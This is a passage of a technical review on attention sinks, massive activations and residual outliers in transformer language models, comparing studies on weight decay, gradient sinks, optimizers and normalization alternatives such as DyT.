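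| $\beta_2$ of 0.999 instead of 0.95 | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the sink rate indicates how well optimization is going. The table mostly supports this, since models with lower perplexity have higher sink rates, except for the model whose learning rate stayed high. That model has the second-highest sink rate but a worse perplexity than the baseline, although Sun and colleagues list its setting among the favourable ones.

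Activation size does not track perplexity. Training without weight decay makes the largest activation more than three times the baseline's, but perplexity is slightly worse and there are fewer sinks. The model with the lowest perplexity in the table has one of the smallest maximum activations. Sun and colleagues argue that this is because normalization already turns a token with massive activations into a nearly constant vector, so making the activations even larger changes little in the next block.

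Sinks are less closely tied to good optimization in the small models trained by Gu and colleagues. Raising the weight decay coefficient from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the sink rate from 18.18% to 41.08%, but it also raised validation loss from 3.73 to 3.80. At a coefficient of 5, the model learned very little and had almost no sinks. A model apparently has to train reasonably well to form sinks, but a model with more sinks is not necessarily better.

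Weight decay therefore has opposite effects on sinks and massive activations. Moderate decay goes with more sinks in both studies, but with much smaller massive activations in the one study that measured their size. If massive activations grew only to create sinks, it would be hard to explain why they are largest in a model with relatively few sinks.

### How a sink collects gradients

In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) propose a three-step explanation of why outliers grow during training, based on backpropagation, the backward pass that computes how each internal value affects the loss.

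It begins with the attention weights, which carry values forward and gradients back. Let $\delta_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to a head's output at token $t$. Since the output is $\sum_s A_{ts}v_s$, the gradient for the value vector of token $s$ is

$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t\ge s}A_{ts}\,\delta_t$$

A token that receives attention from many later tokens receives a share of each one's gradient. Suppose that each token in a text of 2,048 gives half its attention to the first token. The weights in the sink's column add up to about 1,024, while the other tokens' columns average about 0.5. If all the $\delta_t$ were equal, the sink's value vector would get a gradient about 2,000 times as long as an average token's. If they pointed in unrelated directions, they would partly cancel, and the sink's gradient would be about 23 times as long as a single $\delta_t$.

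Chen and colleagues call this concentration a gradient sink. To measure it, they take the gradient at the normalized input to each attention block and divide its length at the first token by its average length over the next 31 tokens. The median ratio was typically between 10 and 100, both in models they trained and in four open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. For the open models, they computed the gradients on new text after training, so these are not the ones that shaped the models.

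Most of the excess comes through the value vectors and some through the keys. None comes through the first token's query, because that token attends only to itself.

RMSNorm then limits how much of this gradient passes into the residual stream. Multiplying a hidden state by 10 leaves the output of RMSNorm unchanged, so a nudge of fixed size has only a tenth of the effect on the larger state. With $y=\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$ and gains $g_i$,

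$$\lVert\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\rVert\;\le\;\frac{\max_i|g_i|}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\,\lVert\nabla_y\mathcal{L}\rVert$$

The 4,096-dimensional token in the earlier example has one value of 2,600, one of 1,500, and the rest at 0.2. Its root mean square is about 47, compared with 0.2 without the two large values. The largest gradient that RMSNorm can pass back is therefore about 235 times smaller with them.

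The last step is the proposal that massive activations grow in response to gradient sinks and keep training stable by damping them. In the models that Chen and colleagues measured, the first token's gradient grew much larger as it passed back through the attention block, and RMSNorm then shrank it. As a result, the gradient in the residual stream usually had about the same norm before the block as after it. These measurements show that the damping occurs and is large enough to matter, but they don't establish that massive activations exist for this purpose, because RMSNorm would damp the gradient of any large hidden state, whatever its cause.

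### Damping the gradient another way

If massive activations grow because the sink's gradient needs damping, they should shrink when something else does the damping. Chen and colleagues tested this with a change they call V-scale, which multiplies each value vector by a factor that depends on its length:

$$\hat v=\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2+C}\,v$$

Each head learns its own $C$. Value vectors much longer than $\sqrt C$ pass through almost unchanged, as do their gradients. If a value vector is a tenth as long as $\sqrt C$, only about 1% of its gradient gets through in most directions and about 3% along the vector itself. Sink tokens usually have short value vectors, so the change mainly affects them. The change does not modify queries or keys, so it does not directly alter the attention weights.

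In models with 0.3 billion parameters, the median gradient-sink ratio fell from 40.3 to 5.6. Attention sinks remained as strong and were slightly stronger in several layers, but the first token's hidden state became much smaller. A pair of models with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The larger V-scale model predicted text as well as its baseline, with a perplexity of 22.83 on Wikipedia compared with 22.84. It was better at finding one of several facts hidden in a text of 2,048 tokens, scoring 71.64% compared with the baseline's 65.04%.

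V-scale also shortens the sink's value vector in the forward pass, which might itself remove the need for massive activations. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained a 0.3-billion-parameter control that used the original value vectors in the forward pass and applied the V-scale rule only to the gradients. The massive activations shrank by a similar amount, and substantial sinks remained. This is the best evidence for their account, because the forward computation was standard.

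The control shows that gradients through the value vectors drive the growth of massive activations. It is less clear whether the activations grow because they damp those gradients. Gradient descent lowers the loss and does not directly favor smaller gradients, and no single block can push the hidden state to become longer, because its RMSNorm ignores length. Another possibility is that these gradients train the early layers to give the sink a constant, harmless value vector, and that the layers do this by producing large activations. Weakening the gradients would then shrink the activations too.

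Chen and colleagues studied only Llama-like models without mixture-of-experts layers, and they note that the optimizer and the data may also shape the outliers.

### Which dimensions become massive

The gradient bound gives the size a hidden state must reach to damp a given gradient, but it doesn't predict which dimension will grow or when growth will stop. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, studied these questions in small models of their own and in checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models for research on training. Their own models are too small for the usual threshold of 100, so they count the largest value on the sink token as the massive activation.

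Which dimension becomes the largest outlier depends on the random seed. In the 51-million-parameter model, it was dimension 207 with one seed and 263 with another. Three versions of Pythia-410M that differ only in their seeds have no dimension in common among their top three. The dimensions that end up largest emerge early in training. In the main version of Pythia-410M, the final top three were already the largest at about step 4,000 of 143,000. In the 51-million-parameter model, the largest was first dimension 221, then 308, then 207, which remained the largest from about step 5,000.

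Over the rest of training, the other large dimensions fade. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000, the top three dimensions' share of the sink token's squared length in Pythia-410M rose from 55% to 99%. These three dimensions can also compensate for one another. At step 16,000, deleting any one of them lowered attention to the sink by at most 0.015, while deleting all three lowered it by 0.08.

McClendon and colleagues also tested what damps the gradient. They deleted large dimensions one at a time in the 51-million-parameter model and measured the gradient on the sink token. Whichever dimension they deleted, the gradient followed the token's root mean square, of which the massive activation contributed only about 5%. This supports the formula that Chen and colleagues rely on, but it means that no single dimension has a special role in damping. In fully trained models, where two or three dimensions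 make up almost the whole length of the vector, the distinction between those dimensions and the root mean square matters less.

Larger dimensions also tend to have smaller gains. As the massive activation grew, its gain fell from about 1.0 to 0.69. The eight largest dimensions all ended with gains between 0.65 and 0.84, compared with a median of about 1.25. This pattern weakens the case that the gain of 0.004 on dimension 304 in Qiu and colleagues' model indicates a special function, although the gains here are all much larger than 0.004.

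### Weight decay and the size of the peak

In the 51-million-parameter model, nearly every large dimension of the sink token rises to a peak and then declines. To find out why, McClendon and colleagues restarted training from a checkpoint near the peak, with and without weight decay. The median activation kept growing without weight decay, but with it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate also decreased on schedule.

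This comparison shows that weight decay causes the decline in the typical activation. The result for the massive activation is weaker, because that activation levelled off at a constant learning rate instead of falling. Shrinking weights do not fully explain its later decline either. With a decay coefficient of 0.1, the weights that write to the massive dimension grew slightly longer during the decline, from 10.8 to 11.5, but produced less activation per unit of length. McClendon and colleagues did not find out why.

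They have a better explanation for the height of the peak. Call the weights that write to the dimension $w$. At each step AdamW makes the change

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,(\tilde g+\lambda w)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\tilde g$ is the gradient after AdamW has rescaled it, and $\lambda$ is the decay coefficient. The weights grow as long as the gradient pushes them outward faster than decay pulls them in:

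$$\tilde G=\frac{-\langle w,\tilde g\rangle}{\lVert w\rVert^2}>\lambda$$

Suppose that the activation $m$ is proportional to $\lVert w\rVert$ and that the outward push weakens in proportion to $1/m$. Then $\tilde G$ falls as $1/m^2$, and growth stops when $1/m^2$ is proportional to $\lambda$, so

$$m_{\text{peak}}\propto\lambda^{-1/2}$$

With a $1/m$ push, the peak should scale as the decay coefficient to the power −0.5, so quadrupling the coefficient should halve the peak. When McClendon and colleagues varied the coefficient between 0.05 and 0.4, they measured an exponent between −0.51 and −0.57, and the peak came earlier with stronger decay. They chose the $1/m$ push to match these peaks, so the agreement is not an independent test. But the weights also grew with the square root of time before the peak, as a push of that form implies.

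RMSNorm damps gradients in the same $1/m$ proportion as the push, but AdamW largely cancels slow changes in gradient size. McClendon and colleagues do not assume that the damping and the push have the same cause.

The 7-billion-parameter runs of Sun and colleagues are consistent with this, since activations were far larger without weight decay. Their model trained on twice as many tokens also had an activation less than half as large, as expected if the longer run had gone further past its peak. Comparing two finished models can't establish that, because each followed its own learning-rate schedule.

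### Drifting spikes and fixed channels

The gradient-sink and life-cycle results concern massive activations, because all the measurements are at the sink token. There is less evidence on how residual sinks develop.

The closest observations come from *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which tracks where large values appear in models during training with 4-bit arithmetic. Between about steps 400 and 5,400, the large values moved from one channel (dimension) to another. By step 15,000 they had settled in a small set of channels and stayed there. Dong and colleagues call these "hot channels".

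This resembles the early competition among massive dimensions, but the hot channels are not strictly residual sinks, because Dong and colleagues show them in the activations of two kinds of projection inside the blocks, not in the residual stream. The pattern makes it plausible that residual sinks also settle after an unstable start. Confirming this would require tracking each residual stream dimension's average size over all tokens throughout training.

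Dong and colleagues also found that the two projections in SwiGLU feed-forward blocks became steadily more alike during training, which brings the blocks closer to the squaring amplifier described earlier. They cite earlier work that attributes this alignment to weight decay. If that is right, weight decay both helps to build the amplifier and limits its output. The limiting effect seems to be stronger, because the model that Sun and colleagues trained without weight decay had by far the largest activations.

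### Why outliers line up with single dimensions

Nothing in the architecture obviously requires an outlier to occupy one dimension. Every block reads the residual stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. If it weren't for the per-dimension gains, one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices to match, and get a model that makes the same predictions with each outlier spread over thousands of dimensions.

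Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, asked what breaks this symmetry. In their 200-million-parameter model, a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier dimensions out of 1,280. They used the threshold of 6 from Dettmers and colleagues, so these outliers are closer to residual sinks than to massive activations. They measured alignment with single dimensions by kurtosis, which is 3 for normally distributed values and higher when a few values are extreme.

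They first used a single normalization gain for all dimensions. The outliers remained and were, if anything, more extreme. To test whether the limited precision of computer arithmetic was responsible, they then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. When every block used the same rotation, kurtosis in the residual stream was almost exactly 3, but the outliers reappeared in the rotated coordinates in which the blocks computed. When every block had its own rotation, the outliers nearly vanished in those coordinates too. Both models learned as well as the original.

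That left Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, as the most likely cause. Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam follows a path that depends on the choice of coordinates, because it divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's own gradient. If two weights have gradients of 1 and 0.01, plain gradient descent changes the first weight a hundred times as much as the second, while Adam's first step changes both by the same amount. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the gradients are about 0.71 and −0.70. Adam again moves the same distance along each axis, but in the original coordinates this step changes only the first weight.

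Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only provisionally, because they did not train a model with another optimizer. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *From Attention to Activation*, using versions of GPT-2 with 130 million parameters. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 3.2 with plain gradient descent, but plain gradient descent gave a much worse perplexity, 33.4 compared with 26.6. Adding momentum, which averages recent gradients, gave a kurtosis of 5.0 and a perplexity of 25.3, but this model trained for eight times as long.

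OrthoAdam rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's scaling, and rotates the result back. It ran at about Adam's speed and lowered kurtosis to 3.0, with a perplexity of 26.8.

McClendon and colleagues add evidence that Adam's scaling also sustains massive activations. In Pythia-410M, the raw gradient pushes the large dimensions outward with a relative force of about 0.0001, far below the decay coefficient of 0.01. After Adam-style scaling, the force on these dimensions exceeds the coefficient, while the force on random dimensions stays near zero. The scaled force doesn't predict which large dimensions will survive, because it is about the same on those that later collapse.

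### Training without the usual outliers

Changing the optimizer is not enough on its own to prevent outliers. The models behind the OrthoAdam result also used a single shared gain in RMSNorm and "softmax-1", which adds 1 to the softmax denominator so that a head can give all tokens little attention. With a separate gain for each dimension, the OrthoAdam model's activations had a kurtosis of 380.9. Per-dimension gains therefore seem able to break the symmetry between dimensions even when the optimizer does not.

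Kaul and colleagues report figures for the first token and the other tokens separately, which helps distinguish massive activations from residual sinks. These figures come from longer runs of the GPT-2 model, all with a single gain.

| Optimizer and attention | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Cases where the first token gets the most attention | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
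| Adam, softmax | 514.9 | 141.5 | 52.7% | 22.9 |
| Adam, softmax-1 | 175.4 | 144.2 | 2.4% | 22.7 |
| OrthoAdam, softmax | 446.4 | 20.2 | 42.4% | 23.1 |
| OrthoAdam, softmax-1 | 10.1 | 7.3 | 1.9% | 22.8 |

Softmax-1 greatly reduces the outliers on the first token and leaves those on other tokens unchanged. OrthoAdam does nearly the reverse. In this model, massive activations seem to depend mainly on softmax, and residual sinks mainly on the optimizer. The two effects are harder to separate in a Llama-style model of the same size, where OrthoAdam alone left the kurtosis on other tokens at about 170 and only combining it with softmax-1 lowered it, to 6.9.

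In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied the idea at a much larger scale. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens using Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole instead of scaling every weight separately. They also used a single gain in RMSNorm and added a learned projection that spreads out large values from the token embeddings. The excess kurtosis of its activations, which would be zero if they were normally distributed, was 0.04, compared with as much as 1,818.56 in standard models. The changes added only 2% to the training overhead. Park and colleagues conclude that outliers come from the training strategy and are not inherent to language models.

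This is strong evidence against the claim that training needs outliers in single dimensions. A model without them has no residual sinks in the usual sense. But the factor by which RMSNorm rescales the hidden state depends only on its length, which doesn't change when the coordinates are rotated. So a model could still shrink its other components with a large component spread evenly over all dimensions, provided the next weight matrix ignored that direction. Kurtosis would not reveal this component. When Elhage and colleagues rotated the activations of a model full of outliers, kurtosis dropped to almost exactly 3.

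A result from Kaul and colleagues suggests that large values can spread out without disappearing. In their 350-million-parameter model with OrthoAdam and softmax-1, kurtosis was 3.1, but the largest activation on tokens after the first still averaged 333 across layers. If the values are close to normally distributed, ordinary entries must be at least in the tens. Rescaling by a hidden outlier would require these large values to share one direction, which this result doesn't show.

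Researchers could settle whether Muon removed the residual sink or only hid it by measuring how much of each hidden state in Park and colleagues' model lies along the largest shared direction, and how strongly the following weights respond to that direction. If the component is large but the weights barely respond to it, Muon only hid the sink. If there is no large component, that would be strong evidence against Qiu and colleagues' claim that training needs outliers or a substitute, unless Muon or the other two changes provide the substitute.

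## What happens when outliers or normalization are removed

Experiments that delete outliers from trained models agree fairly well, but experiments that prevent outliers from forming during training seem to contradict each other. Qiu and colleagues found that replacing normalization with Dynamic Tanh (DyT), which squashes each dimension separately, makes a model much worse. Sun and colleagues made the same replacement in 2026 without any loss in performance.

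### Deleting massive activations from trained models

In a 2024 study, Sun and colleagues set four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, editing the hidden state only once, at the layer where they first appear. Perplexity became infinite, and average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. In LLaMA2-13B, perplexity rose from 4.88 to 5,729 and accuracy fell from 71.94% to 37.50%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. Setting the massive activations to their averages over 100 texts was also harmless, with accuracy at 68.94% in the 7B model and 71.92% in the 13B model.

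Both models clearly use their massive activations, so the activations are functional in the weakest sense. But zeroing them also rescales the token's other values. In the earlier example of a token with values of 2,600 and 1,500, deleting both makes every other value about 235 times larger after RMSNorm. The token loses the key that made it a sink, and its ordinary content reaches the next block at full strength. Su and colleagues' fixed-divisor test in hybrid models suggests that losing the large values causes much of the damage by itself.

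*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the zeroing test on 18 models, with the start-of-text token in front of each text. OLMo-2-7B had no massive activations. The table gives the perplexity of the other 17 models on Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Unedited | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Phi-2 | 64.40 | 64.30 |
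| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172.25 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| OLMo-7B-0724 | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
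| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | about 3 × 10²⁴ |

Perplexity changes by less than 3% in the first five models and by about 11% or less in the next three. The Llama and Mistral models, Gemma-7B and the older OLMo collapse. Setting the massive activations to their averages makes almost no difference in any model, even in Falcon-7B and two Gemma-3 models, where massive activations also occur on ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold".

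Owen and colleagues conclude that some models still work without their massive activations, especially models without gated feed-forward blocks such as SwiGLU. They found no reliable way to predict which models will collapse when the activations are removed. The damage tends to be worst in models where the activations appear abruptly, stay level through the middle layers and vanish abruptly at the end, but Gemma-7B collapses without following this pattern.

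Deleting the massive activations only once may explain part of the difference. In OPT and Phi-2, massive activations build up gradually over many layers, and in Falcon-2-11B they rise in several steps, so later blocks in these models could restore what the edit removed. If so, the harmless results show only that one deletion doesn't get rid of massive activations, and the models may still use them. Measuring activations in the later layers after the edit would show whether they return.

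Removing the start token provides a rough second test in three Gemma models, which form massive activations only when the text begins with that token. Without it, perplexity rises from 6.40 to 311 million in Gemma-7B, from 8.05 to 57 in Gemma-2-2B and from 6.38 to 123 in Gemma-2-9B. The result for Gemma-2-9B is odd, since zeroing its massive activations raised perplexity only to 7.09. Either the start token matters to this model for some other reason, or the zeroed values come back in later layers.

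### Capping large values during training

Qiu and colleagues tested whether training requires outliers by training models from scratch under different restrictions. Each model had about 2 billion parameters, 28 layers and a hidden state of 2,048 dimensions, and was trained on 120 billion tokens. When a change added or removed parameters, the researchers adjusted the feed-forward width to compensate.

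| Change | Largest activation | Final loss | Effect of the change on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 | |
| Values capped at 10 or 100 | Diverged | Diverged | |
| Values capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 | +0.006 |
| Sigmoid GLU instead of SwiGLU | 1,300 | 1.975 | +0.011 |
| Linear attention instead of softmax | 510 | 1.933 | −0.031 |
| DyT instead of RMSNorm, lower learning rate | 73 | 2.216 | +0.252 |
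| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 | −0.007 |
| Gated attention, values capped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 | +0.003 |
| Gated attention, values capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.958 | +0.001 |

The simplest restriction is clipping, which caps values in the residual stream at a threshold. With a cap of 10 or 100, training broke down early. With a cap of 1,000, the loss jumped repeatedly and ended slightly higher. Gated attention greatly weakens sinks and massive activations, and a model that used it could train even with a cap of 10. Qiu and colleagues infer that the instability comes mainly from interfering with attention sinks, and that residual sinks contribute less to performance.

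The breakdowns are good evidence that this training recipe relies on large values, but it is less clear that the recipe needs them for rescaling, because a cap also interferes with training in other ways. A later block can no longer exactly cancel what an earlier block wrote if the cap cuts off part of it. With the usual form of clipping, a value held at the cap also passes no gradient back to the weights that produced it.

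Capping activations doesn't strictly prevent rescaling either, because RMSNorm responds to the relative sizes of the values. An outlier of 10 among values of 0.01 has the same effect as an outlier of 1,000 among values of 1, so a model with a cap of 10 could in principle keep the same rescaling by shrinking its other activations.

Something similar happened when Owen and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with 1 billion parameters using Target Variance Rescaling, which rescales the weights during training to keep their variance near a target. Compared with a model trained without it, average accuracy on seven tests rose from 50.3% to 52.5%, and the largest activation fell from 1,416 to 235. But the median also fell, from 0.8 to 0.2, so the largest activation was still more than 1,000 times the median. The absolute size of the largest activation is therefore a poor measure of whether an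 outlier can still rescale the rest, and Qiu and colleagues report only the absolute size for their capped models.

### Whether the small differences are real

Several effects in the table are only a few thousandths, and two runs of the same model can differ by that much if they start from different random weights. Qiu and colleagues do not report repeated runs. In the best available comparison, *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) trained each model three times. Three standard models with 64 million parameters ended with losses of 3.622, 3.632 and 3.640. Three with 1.3 billion parameters ended between 3.335 and 3.355.

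The standard deviation was 0.008 to 0.009 in both cases, so two single runs would typically differ by about 0.012. The harm from clipping (0.001 to 0.006) could therefore easily be chance, and so could the 0.011 for sigmoid GLU. But Verma used at most 118 million tokens, about a thousandth of what Qiu and colleagues used, and longer runs may well vary less. As expected, the tighter cap did more harm and gated attention reduced the harm, which mildly supports a real effect, but a few repeated runs would be far better evidence. The breakdowns and the DyT result are much too large to be noise of this kind.

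### Changing the parts that produce outliers

Linear attention, which has no softmax, lowered the largest activation from 6,000 to 510. Massive activations disappeared, but residual sinks remained. This fits the view that massive activations depend on softmax and residual sinks depend on RMSNorm.

The linear-attention model also had a lower loss than the softmax model, by 0.031. So training doesn't need softmax sinks or the massive activations that go with them, at least if some substitute is available. The linear-attention model probably has one, because the design that Qiu and colleagues cite, the gated delta network, has its own gates. Linear attention also changes how the model stores and retrieves everything it has read, so we can't attribute the lower loss to the missing outliers.

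Sigmoid GLU uses a sigmoid gate in the feed-forward block. Unlike the swish gate in SwiGLU, this gate can't exceed 1, so the block's output grows more slowly with its input. During training, activations peaked above 40,000 with SwiGLU and at around 10,000 with sigmoid GLU. Qiu and colleagues suggest that sigmoid GLU performs worse because it limits outlier-driven rescaling.

The experiment supports the rescaling explanation only weakly. A final peak of 1,300 is still very large, and if the ordinary values are near 1, an outlier of that size can shrink them more than twentyfold. The sigmoid also changes the computation on every token, including those without outliers, and earlier researchers had found that it works less well in these blocks. The better evidence is that sigmoid GLU catches up once the model has gates.

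### What DyT keeps of normalization and what it drops

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, proposed DyT after plotting the outputs of normalization layers against their inputs. For about 99% of values the relationship was nearly a straight line, but normalization squashed the extreme values, so the whole plot had the S shape of the tanh function. DyT copies that shape directly:

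$$\mathrm{DyT}(x)_i=\gamma_i\tanh(\alpha x_i)+\beta_i$$

All dimensions share one learned number $\alpha$, and each dimension $i$ has its own learned gain $\gamma_i$ and shift $\beta_i$. With $\alpha=1$, a gain of 1 and no shift, an input of 0.5 becomes 0.46, an input of 3 becomes 0.995, and an input of 1,000 becomes 1. The large value has no effect on the other dimensions.

When a token has an extreme value, RMSNorm squashes that value and shrinks the token's other values. Zhu and colleagues thought the squashing made normalization indispensable, while Qiu and colleagues emphasize the shrinking. DyT keeps the squashing and drops the shrinking, so it is the best available test of outlier-driven rescaling in the residual stream. When Zhu and colleagues removed DyT's tanh and kept only $\alpha$, training failed in both image models they tested, so squashing seems to matter for stability.

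DyT still provides an overall scale. In trained image models, $\alpha$ ended up close to the inverse of the standard deviation of the layer's inputs. But $\alpha$ is the same for all tokens, whereas RMSNorm computes a separate divisor for each token. If a DyT model can match a normalized one, a scale that varies from token to token can't be essential.

### Two opposite results

In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the DyT model diverged at the standard model's learning rate of 0.0043. They tried four rates from 0.0005 to 0.004, and DyT trained successfully only at the lowest. Its largest activation was 73, but its loss was 2.216, compared with 1.964 for the standard model. That difference of 0.252 corresponds to a perplexity about 29% higher. The paper gives the difference as 0.259, which is the gap from the model with gated attention. Qiu and colleagues conclude that outlier-driven rescaling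 is essential for stability and performance.

Sun and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2026 with their 7-billion-parameter models. Besides DyT, they tested sandwich normalization, which adds a second RMSNorm to each block's output before it joins the residual stream. In a variant, they kept the output normalization but normalized inputs only for queries and keys.

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
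|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, inputs normalized only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DyT | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

All three alternatives have much smaller peaks than the standard model, and none has a higher perplexity. Attention sinks remain in all of them and are most common with DyT. Sun and colleagues examined the DyT model's attention and found that the model still uses the first token as a fixed reference point, though it must do so without relying on massive activations.

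Perplexities rounded to one decimal place are too coarse to show differences as small as those in the clipping experiments, since a change from 10.0 to 10.1 is about 0.01 in loss. But a penalty like the one Qiu and colleagues found for DyT would have raised perplexity from 10.1 to about 13, so rounding can't explain the conflict between the two DyT results.

### Why the DyT results differ

Three other groups have trained language models with DyT, and their results help narrow down the causes. The learning rates in the table are the peak rates of the DyT models.

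| Study | Parameters | Training tokens | Learning rate | DyT compared with normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 7 to 70 billion | 200 billion | 0.00015 to 0.0003 | Loss 0 to 0.01 higher |
| Sun and colleagues, 2026 | 7 billion | 100 billion (stated) | 0.0003 | Perplexity 10.0, not 10.1 |
| Owen and colleagues | 1 billion | 100 billion | 0.0006 | Accuracy 49.9%, not 50.3% |
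| Qiu and colleagues | 2 billion | 120 billion | 0.0005 | Loss 0.252 higher |
| Verma | 0.06 to 3.8 billion | 0.118 billion | 0.0001 to 0.0003 | Loss 10% to 28% higher |

Model size probably doesn't explain the conflict. Owen and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model is similar to the one in Qiu and colleagues' experiment. It has the same 2,048 dimensions and was trained on nearly as much text with a slightly higher learning rate, yet DyT lowered its accuracy by only 0.4 points.

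The models of Zhu and colleagues give a rough way to convert between loss and accuracy. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters lowered the loss by 0.14 and raised average accuracy by 3.6 points. At that rate, a loss penalty of 0.252 would lower accuracy by about six points. This estimate is rough because the tests and models differ, but it is much larger than 0.4 points.

The learning rate probably explains more. Qiu and colleagues compared a DyT model trained at 0.0005 with a standard model trained at 0.0043, and do not report a standard model trained at the lower rate. Their penalty therefore combines the effects of removing RMSNorm and cutting the learning rate to less than an eighth. A lower rate can have a large effect by itself. When Sun and colleagues cut their standard model's rate to a quarter, its loss rose by about 0.16. That figure doesn't carry over directly, because their runs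 were short, which makes a low rate especially harmful. The other comparisons in the table used the same or nearly the same rate for both models, and only Verma's, which used by far the least text, showed more than a small penalty.

DyT also needs careful settings in language models. Zhu and colleagues found that the starting value of $\alpha$ affected performance substantially in these models, but made little difference in most other kinds. For a model with 2,048 dimensions, they recommend starting at 1.0 before attention blocks and 0.5 elsewhere. For a model with 8,192 dimensions, they recommend 0.2 and 0.05, respectively. They also multiply the token embeddings by a learned number that starts at $\sqrt d$, because without it the activations were too small and training hardly progressed.

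Owen and colleagues followed this advice and also had to tune the size of the initial weights, because other values gave drastically worse results. Qiu and colleagues report neither a starting value for $\alpha$ nor any scaling of the embeddings. The 2026 study by Sun and colleagues doesn't give these settings either, but its coauthor Jiachen Zhu was first author of the DyT paper and presumably knew how to choose them.

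Poor settings alone could produce a penalty of this size. In Verma's models with 64 million parameters, starting $\alpha$ at 0.5 instead of 3.0 raised the loss from 4.196 to 5.154. But even the best setting was 15.5% worse than normalization, and these models used a low learning rate, so neither the starting value nor the learning rate explains the whole penalty. With $\alpha$ starting at 2.0, doubling the training steps reduced the penalty from 18.8% to 10.6%, so some of the harm Verma measured is just slower learning in very short runs. But with only 1 million training tokens, DyT lowered the loss of the smallest model by 27%, apparently because squashing kept the model from memorizing.

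The random seed may also have played a part. In Verma's Llama-style models, two of six DyT runs failed to train, and which ones failed depended on the seed. When Verma replaced SwiGLU with a similar block that uses another gating function, all three runs succeeded, while changing either of two attention components did not help. Verma attributes the failures to large values from SwiGLU, which push DyT into the flat part of the tanh curve, where little gradient gets through. Qiu and colleagues ran each setting only once, so they can't tell whether DyT always fails at a learning rate of 0.001 or only sometimes.

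The two groups may also have used different versions of DyT. Qiu and colleagues give the standard formula, while Sun and colleagues only describe an element-wise replacement and cite both the original DyT paper and a later one on a related function.

The most likely explanation is that DyT works about as well as RMSNorm at modest learning rates if the settings are right, and fails at high ones. This limit doesn't hurt DyT in Sun and colleagues' set-up, because even the standard model does best at a rate of 0.0006 and gets worse at 0.0012. At 0.0006 the standard model reaches a perplexity of 10.0, which eliminates DyT's apparent lead. Qiu and colleagues train a smaller model at a much higher rate, where DyT fails.

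This explanation would be wrong if a standard model trained at 0.0005 in Qiu and colleagues' set-up still had a loss near 1.96. One reason for some doubt is that DyT looks worse against a stronger baseline. When Owen and colleagues added Target Variance Rescaling to both models, the normalized model scored 52.5% and the DyT model scored 50.3%.

The successful DyT runs are the strongest evidence so far against the claim that training needs outliers or a substitute, because DyT rules out outlier-driven rescaling in the residual stream. But this evidence applies only to residual sinks. The models still used softmax, and attention sinks survived in the DyT models of both Sun and colleagues and Owen and colleagues. The failures at high learning rates support the narrower claim that fast training needs normalization or something like it. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, gates recover most of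 the performance lost with DyT, which suggests that DyT performs worse because it lacks some form of rescaling, not because it lacks outliers as such.

### What the word "artifact" covers

Sun and colleagues call the overlap between massive activations and attention sinks "largely an architectural artifact". Their evidence is that changes to normalization shrink massive activations but leave sinks in place, while gates remove sinks with little effect on perplexity. This doesn't imply that either is useless. In their account, massive activations work as implicit parameters that help create sinks, and sinks regulate how much each head contributes.

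The evidence from sandwich normalization is weaker than that from DyT. Sandwich normalization keeps the RMSNorm at the input of each block, so a large value can still shrink the others. Sun and colleagues report the largest activation, 520, but not its ratio to ordinary values, and they did not measure residual sinks. A peak of that size may be enough for the same mechanism to work on a smaller scale.

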